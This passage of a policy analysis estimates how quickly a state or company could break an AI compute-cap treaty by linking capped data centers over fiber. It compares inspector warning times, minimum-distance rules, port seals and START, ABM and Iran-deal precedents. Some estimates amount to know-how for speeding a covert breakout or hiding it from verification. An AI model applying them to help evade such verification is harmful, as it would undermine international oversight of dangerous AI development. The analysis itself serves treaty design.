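For a prepared backbone owner, J is 3 and N × e is 4.75. The joint run then takes 289/4.75, or about 61 days, which leaves 31 days of warning without inspectors and 56 with them. The last column of the table shows the warning if a staff member convinces other governments on day 20. All times are in days.

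| Case | Joint training starts | Breakout time | Warning without inspectors | Warning with inspectors | Warning if staff talk on day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, prepared | 3 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 44 |
| Backbone, prepared, model half trained | 3 | 33 | 0 | 25 | 13 |
| Backbone, unprepared | 47 | 112 | 35 | 60 | 92 |
| Spare fiber, government order | 27 | 83 | 26 | 51 | 63 |
| Spare fiber, unprepared company | 267 | 274 | 0 | 2 | 254 |
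| New cable on the surface, government order | 32 | 87 | 25 | 50 | 67 |
| New 10 km lateral, unprepared company | 213 | 234 | 0 | 16 | 214 |

In most rows, resident inspectors add 25 days of warning, which is the difference between the two assumed delays. If inspectors instead visited once a month, they would notice the exchange about 15 days later on average, which would remove more than half of the added warning.

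In the two middle columns, a longer link time slightly reduces the warning, by about a fifth of a day for each extra day in the prepared cases, because the first site keeps training meanwhile and leaves less training for the joint run. Slow construction gives other parties more warning only in the last column, where they learn its purpose early.

The two unprepared companies that have to build or equip a link give hardly any warning, but linking gets them the model only 18 and 58 days earlier than training at one site would. The table leaves out a company that needs a new 200 km route because training at one site would finish before the route was ready.

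Trial runs could provide earlier evidence if the owner is unprepared. The unprepared backbone owner in the table spends 42 days on integration, during which inspectors could see the sites begin to exchange gradients. The inspectors would still have to show that the trials were more than a lawful rehearsal.

### How much time a response needs

Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave the response to others, so any estimate of how long a response would take is rough. If the parties have agreed in advance what to do, they might need three days to authorize a response and 14 to carry it out, or 17 days in total. Without such an agreement, negotiation might take a month and the measures another two months to take effect, or 90 days in total.

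A 17-day response is fast enough for every prepared owner except one with a half-trained model and no inspectors. A 90-day response is too slow in every case if other parties recognize the plan only when joint training starts. It works only if someone reveals the plan early and the owner is slow. Even the longest warning in the table is shorter than the year of warning that governments wanted in the Iran deal.

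The kind of response matters as much as its speed. Export controls can't stop the run because the chips are already at the sites. Sanctions work only if they persuade the owner to stop. If a company is cheating on its own, its government can order it to shut down the run or cut the fiber, and inspectors can confirm this within a day. If the government is behind the run, other states have to rely on pressure or on direct disruption, which risks escalation.

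Stopping the run also leaves the owner with a partly trained model. In the prepared backbone case, inspectors would recognize the violation on day 8, and a 17-day response would end the run on day 25, when training is 37 percent complete. Without inspectors, the run would end on day 50, at about 77 percent. Under a plain site cap, the owner could then finish the model lawfully at one site in another 66 days. Unless the response includes deleting or securing the weights, it would therefore delay the model more than prevent it.

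### Twelve months' notice

A party can also leave the treaty openly. Article XV of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, a version of MIRI's treaty, allows withdrawal only if extraordinary events threaten a country's supreme interests. It requires 12 months' notice, which is longer than any breakout time in the illustrative cases.

Under the article, the departing state must also cooperate with the treaty's inspectorate during the year and either give up its covered chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. The aim is to certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. Other members may still take protective action against a former member if credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence.

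Without the duty to give up chips, a notice period would be much weaker. Under a plain site cap, a departing state could spend the year of notice building links, rehearsing, and training a model at one site (the training takes 292 days). Even if it waited until the notice expired and then started training from scratch with a prepared backbone, the other parties would have about 14 months between the announcement and the finished model. With the four-month notice period that Finke recommends, they would have about six months.

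The notice requirement gives no warning if a state leaves without announcing it, and a state planning a surprise has no reason to give notice. But the requirement does prevent a state that links its sites without notice from claiming that it left lawfully.

Article XV of the draft treaty also limits the other members. In 2019 the US left a 1987 missile treaty with Russia, citing Russian non-compliance. A state that wanted to leave the draft treaty for the same reason would have to wait a year and surrender its own chips, while the cheating rival could finish a model in about two months. The state would have to respond as a member, through the protective actions the draft provides.

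## Whether a minimum distance between sites buys time

A treaty could require capped sites to be a minimum distance apart, such as 300 or 1,000 km. The distance would barely slow a joint training run. It would also add little time to linking the sites where fiber already exists, but it could add much more where crews have to lay new cable.

### How much distance slows training

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel 1 km through ordinary fiber. When five sites exchange gradients around a ring, each part of the gradient makes eight hops between neighbors, four to add up the sites' values and four to distribute the sum.

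| Fiber between neighbors | One way | Round trip | Eight hops | Share of a 10-second step | Added to a 58-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 0.5 ms | 1 ms | 4 ms | 0.04 percent | About half an hour |
| 1,000 km | 5 ms | 10 ms | 40 ms | 0.4 percent | Less than 6 hours |
| 5,000 km | 25 ms | 50 ms | 200 ms | 2 percent | 28 hours |

The last column assumes that the chips wait during every hop. They lose less time if the sites send gradients in the background. Using both directions of the ring, as in Epoch AI's 4,800 km design, halves the number of hops. Neighboring sites would need 25,000 km of fiber between them for delay alone to slow the run by 10 percent, but no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. Low-communication training reduces the effect of delay further.

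Delay would matter more with many sites. Fifty sites of the same size would finish a step in about 1 second, and the 98 hops around their ring would take about half a second at 1,000 km per hop. The owner could avoid most of this delay by having the sites send their parts directly to one another instead of around the ring.

Distance also makes the network harder to tune. At 32 Tbit/s, about 40 GB of data arrives during one round trip between sites 1,000 km apart, so the switches need larger buffers. The network card that Li, Golden and colleagues cite would carry only about 1.6 Gbit/s per connection at that distance, but 20,000 connections would fill the link, and a site with 100,000 chips can open that many. Distance therefore adds some integration work but doesn't slow the training run much.

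### Why NVIDIA and Corning got different results

NVIDIA ran the two-site test of its 340-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-4, in Oracle data centers in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. Each site held 1,536 chips. The chips reached 49 percent of their rated speed, compared with 51 percent when all of them were in Chicago, so the two-site run kept over 96 percent of the single-site speed.

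The measured round trip was 21 ms, twice what 1,000 km of fiber would cause. The cable route was probably much longer than the straight line, and equipment along the way may have added some delay. A treaty's minimum distance, if measured on a map, therefore controls the delay only loosely.

Corning's simulation seems to contradict this result. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) simulated two data centers, with up to 8,192 chips in total, training versions of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Training the 175-billion-parameter version on H100 chips took about 26 times as long with the sites 1,000 km apart as with them 0.3 km apart. On slower A100 chips, the ratio was about 4, because each exchange of data had more time to finish while the chips were computing.

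Most of the difference arises because the simulated sites synchronize gradients separately for each layer. The largest GPT-3 has 96 layers, so if each layer waits for one 10 ms round trip, a training step grows by 0.96 seconds. That would make the step 26 times as long only if it normally took about 40 ms. Papavasileiou and colleagues don't give the step length, and each layer may have waited more than once, but the delay was clearly large compared with the computing time.

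NVIDIA's software cuts the gradients into chunks and sends them while the chips are still computing. NVIDIA doesn't give its step length, but if the chips were H100s and each step covered 4 million tokens, a step would take about 5 seconds, and a 21 ms round trip would be 0.4 percent of it. Much of the 4 percent loss therefore probably came from something other than the round-trip delay, such as limited link capacity.

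An owner with badly written software could still lose a lot of time to distance. If five sites 1,000 km apart synchronized 100 layers one after another, with 40 ms of delay for each, a 10-second step would take 4 seconds longer. Combining layers into larger messages, or starting one exchange before the previous one has finished, removes most of that loss. The simulation did not combine layers, which Papavasileiou and colleagues list as future work.

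The paper's conclusion gives 10 to 100 km as the best distance between two clusters because training is still reasonably fast there and hollow-core fiber helps most. Training runs fastest below 10 km, where the simulated chips hardly waited at all. Hollow-core fiber is a newer type in which light travels through a hollow channel instead of glass, making it about 50 percent faster. At 1,000 km, it cut the slowdown from 26 times to about 17 times. The 10 to 100 km range is relevant to a buyer choosing fiber, but it doesn't suggest that a minimum distance of 100 km would hinder a treaty violator.

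Papavasileiou and colleagues also found that distance slowed training less for the larger model, which suggests that it would slow a frontier run less than it would GPT-3. Distance slowed training more with faster chips, but a site cap limits total computing power, so an owner with faster chips would be allowed fewer of them and training steps would not get shorter.

Both companies have a commercial interest in their results. NVIDIA sells chips and network equipment for clusters that span several sites, and Corning sells optical fiber. NVIDIA's result deserves more weight because it comes from a real run with a large model, although that run was on 3,072 chips, far fewer than the linked cluster would use.

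Two academic projects suggest that delay matters mainly when the software isn't designed to handle it. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) studied pipelines, in which each site holds some of the model's layers. With an ordinary schedule, delays add up because the sites wait for one another repeatedly within a step. If a step contained 100 such waits, each as long as a one-way trip between sites, 1,000 km would add half a second and 5,000 km would add 2.5 seconds. The CrossPipe software reorders the work to fill the gaps, which cut training time by up to 33.6 percent compared with traditional schedules.

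*GeoTrain* (2026) tested two programs that decide how to divide a model among three simulated sites. With delays of up to 10 ms, about the one-way delay over 2,000 km of fiber, both programs used two sites. At 50 ms, one program switched to a single site, while the other still used two. Both left out the third site at every delay because it had the weakest chips and the worst connections.

Connections between rented servers can have longer delays than the fiber alone would cause. Chen and colleagues cite measured delays of 30 to 100 ms between cloud regions, with capacities of only 1.4 to 5 Gbit/s. An owner of 100,000-chip sites would not have to rely on such connections.

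### Link time at 50, 300 and 1,000 km

The estimates below use the same steps and construction rates as the spare-fiber and new-cable cases. They assume the owner has the optical equipment in storage or can take it from other routes, and that existing fiber reaches both sites. A 50 km link needs no amplifier huts, a 300 km link needs three, and a 1,000 km link needs 13 at Zayo's average spacing. The number of hut crews grows with the number of huts, and the 1,000 km estimates include five extra days for balancing the longer line.

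| State of the route | 50 km | 300 km | 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private backbone in service | 1 to 5 days | 1 to 5 days | 1 to 5 days |
| Spare fiber, government order | 18 days | 25 days | 30 days |
| Spare fiber, company with a new contract | 83 days | 90 days | 95 days |
| New cable on the surface, government order | 18 days | 30 days | 35 days |
| New buried cable, government order | 45 days | 141 days | 411 days |
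| New buried cable, company with permits within a year | 17 months | 27 months | 53 months |

On existing fiber, increasing the distance between sites from 50 to 1,000 km adds only 12 days to the time needed to link them. Whether the route already has fiber matters much more. At 300 km, a company that has to bury new cable needs 27 months instead of 90 days.

Distance adds the most time when crews have to bury cable, but more crews can offset the delay. A government that put five times as many people on the 1,000 km route could finish in about 103 days instead of 411. A company could also finish the 50 km route in about six months instead of 17 if it needed only simple local permits, like those for a lateral.

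A shortage of hut crews would slow a smaller owner. If the crews for three huts had to equip all 13, a company's link time over spare fiber would rise from 95 days to about 165, and a government's from 30 days to about 63.

Adding 12 days to the time needed to link the sites lengthens breakout time by only about nine days, because one site keeps training in the meantime. If the other parties recognize the violation only after joint training starts, the added link time shortens the warning by two or three days.

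A minimum distance would not delay a company that already has a backbone network. Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, for example, are already connected and are about 1,100 km apart, so they would comply with a 1,000 km rule. Like the cap itself, the rule would encourage companies to build long-distance networks.

### Where distance does matter

Distance causes more delay when it takes the route past a practical limit. Beyond about 120 km, the owner needs amplifier sites. At 1.6 Tbit/s, a ring of five 1,000 km links needs about 150 amplifiers, three times as many as a ring of 300 km links. Taking that many from working lines would mean shutting down about 5,000 km of fiber pairs. If the route also lacks amplifier huts, the owner has to find land and power for 13 of them on every link. Links much longer than 1,000 km may also need signal regeneration.

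A longer route is also more likely to include a stretch with no free fiber pair. Suppose each 100 km has a 95 percent chance of having a free pair, independently of the rest. The chance of a continuous pair is then 86 percent over 300 km and 60 percent over 1,000 km. In practice, the owner could often detour around a stretch with no free pair.

A border between two sites can delay linking them much more than distance does. The government on the other side can refuse permission, demand the carrier's records or order the carrier to cut the link. Requiring one owner's sites to be in different countries would therefore obstruct a breakout better than a 1,000 km rule. But the US and China are unlikely to accept keeping most of their computing power abroad, where host governments could seize it.

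An ocean causes a long delay only if there is no cable with spare capacity. A new cable like MAREA takes at least 21 months, but the sites' owner may only have to lease wavelengths on an existing one. Epoch AI gives MAREA's capacity as 200 Tbit/s, so a 32 Tbit/s link would use 16 percent of it and a 1.6 Tbit/s link less than 1 percent. However, NVIDIA didn't test a transatlantic link.

A large minimum distance would also limit the number of sites. If sites had to be at least 1,000 km apart, an area of 8 million square kilometers, about the size of the contiguous United States, would have room for roughly a dozen. With a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents per site, that would cap the area's total at little more than a million. A 300 km minimum would leave room for more than a hundred sites. Under either rule, a small country might be allowed only one.

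That could be the rule's most useful effect, but a treaty could limit the number of sites directly and let companies build where they can get power. If the rule applied only to sites with the same owner, companies could get around it by putting neighboring sites under different names.

### Other ways to lengthen link time

Rules about each site's connection could cause similar or longer delays without restricting where companies build. One option is to forbid spare fiber pairs into a site. This does little on its own, because an owner willing to cut off its customers could train over the pair that serves them. An owner that wanted to keep its customers would need a new fiber lateral.

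A treaty could also limit the equipment on that pair to 100 Gbit/s in total and require the owner to remove every other long-distance port. Lawful work would still fit within that limit. Customer text from 100,000 chips needs about 16 Gbit/s, a 14 TB checkpoint would take 19 minutes to send, and a 134 TB share of training data would take three hours. But exchanging gradients for a trillion-parameter model would take 160 seconds at every step. One site alone needs 50 seconds per step, so linked sites that exchanged gradients at every step would train more slowly than a single site.

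Inspectors could seal the remaining ports and keep the removed equipment in monitored storage. A government could probably reinstall the equipment in a week, so this would add little to the time needed to link the sites. The seals would be more useful as a warning, because breaking one would itself be a violation and could alert the other parties at once. MIRI warns that an evader can disguise its network traffic with misleading data and with VPNs, which hide where data is going, but neither method would hide a broken seal.

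With resident inspectors, the warning for the prepared backbone owner is 56 days, counted from recognition to the finished model. If reinstalling the ports delays joint training by seven days, and the other parties recognize the broken seals on day 2 instead of day 8, the warning rises to about 67 days. About half of the gain comes from the earlier recognition.

Limits on stored transponders would mainly slow a company that has no other routes to take them from. In the spare-fiber case with short laterals, having to order equipment adds 89 to 359 days during the 2026 shortage, but this delay would shrink once supply recovered. A government or a large cloud company could take modules from working routes within about a week. The limit would also have to be strict, because a ring that sends gradients in the background needs only 20 transponders.

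| Rule | Link time added for a government | Link time added for a company | Cost to lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites 1,000 km apart instead of 50 km, fiber in place | About 12 days | About 12 days | High: fewer possible locations, and existing sites may have to move |
| No spare pairs into the site | None if it cuts off customers, otherwise 12 to 20 days | None if it cuts off customers, otherwise 99 days or more | Moderate: less protection against cable cuts |
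| Ports removed or sealed | About 7 days | About 14 days | Low to moderate: slower backups and upgrades |
| No stored transponders | About a week | About 3 to 12 months during the shortage, or a week with other routes to draw on | Low to moderate: slower repairs |

These are rough estimates, and the delays don't simply add up, because some crews can lay a lateral while others collect equipment. The port rule gives a government seven days, compared with 12 for the distance rule, but it also applies to owners that have a backbone, and the distance rule doesn't delay them at all. The port rule would also restrict commercial training across sites, so companies that already do this, such as Google, would probably resist it.

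None of the four rules would stop low-communication training if it works at this scale. That training would use 16 Gbit/s, which is within a 100 Gbit/s limit, so inspectors would still have to check what the permitted connection carries.

### Arms-control precedents

Arms-control treaties have used minimum distances before. One was START I, a 1991 treaty between the US and the Soviet Union that limited long-range nuclear weapons. Article IV (US Department of State, *START Treaty*) required storage, repair and production facilities for a type of long-range missile to be at least 100 km from any silo base for that type. It also set a 100 km minimum between storage areas for long-range nuclear cruise missiles and air bases whose bombers carried other nuclear weapons.

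START I also limited the spare missiles and installation equipment kept at bases. A silo base could keep two spare missiles of each type with six sets of installation equipment, or four missiles with two sets. Bases for mobile missiles had to store spare missiles separately from spare launchers, and Article V banned systems for reloading launchers quickly. A limit on stored transponders follows the same logic as the limit on installation equipment.

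The 100 km rule is harder to apply to AI. The treaty doesn't give a reason for the distance. But a missile on a truck takes hours to travel 100 km, and other countries may see it on the way. Gradients travel that far in half a millisecond, and the cable that carries them may have been in the ground for years.

The closest precedent for separating capped sites is the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty, 1972). It allowed the US and the Soviet Union two areas each for missile defenses, with at most 100 interceptors and 100 launchers per area. An accompanying text, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), required the centers of a country's two areas to be at least 1,300 km apart, without explaining the number. The treaty banned defense of a whole country, so the distance was probably meant to keep the two areas from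 forming one larger defense.

That rule lasted only two years in practice, because in 1974 the parties agreed to allow each country one area instead of two. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise find it simpler to limit the number of sites than to set a minimum distance between them.

The ABM Treaty also controlled large radars, which a national missile defense would need. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. The agreed statements limited the strength of phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, except at permitted defense sites or for early warning, tracking objects in space or verification. Neither text includes how long such radars take to build, so the texts don't confirm that negotiators restricted radars to gain warning time.

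A rule about location doesn't always prevent disputes. *National Security Decision Directive 313*, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, instructed the American delegation to the treaty's third five-year review to seek Soviet agreement to dismantle radars at Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, and at Gomel. The US could identify the radars it objected to but still had to negotiate their removal.

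Agreements with Iran restricted connections directly. The *Joint Plan of Action* (2013) included the condition "No interconnections between cascades" for the enrichment plant at Fordow. A cascade is a group of centrifuges joined by pipes, and connecting cascades in sequence can enrich uranium further. The condition is the nearest parallel to a ban on linking sites, although the cascades were in one plant that inspectors could enter every day.

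The 2015 deal, whose text is in the UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231* (2016), went further. Iran had to move surplus centrifuges and connecting pipes into storage in another hall at its Natanz plant, under continuous monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It could take centrifuges of the basic type out of storage only to replace broken ones, one for one, after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. At the nearby research plant, Iran had to remove the rotors from one cascade that stayed in place and inject epoxy resin into its pipes.

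An AI agreement could adapt most of these measures. Owners could hand surplus ports and transponders to a monitored store, exchange failed units one for one, and fill empty conduits into a site with resin so that adding a cable would require digging. Amano (2017) confirmed in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran* that Iran had moved surplus centrifuges and infrastructure from Fordow into monitored storage within the one-year deadline, which suggests that inspectors can verify such removals. The equipment could still be reinstalled, but someone would first have to take it from a store that inspectors were watching.
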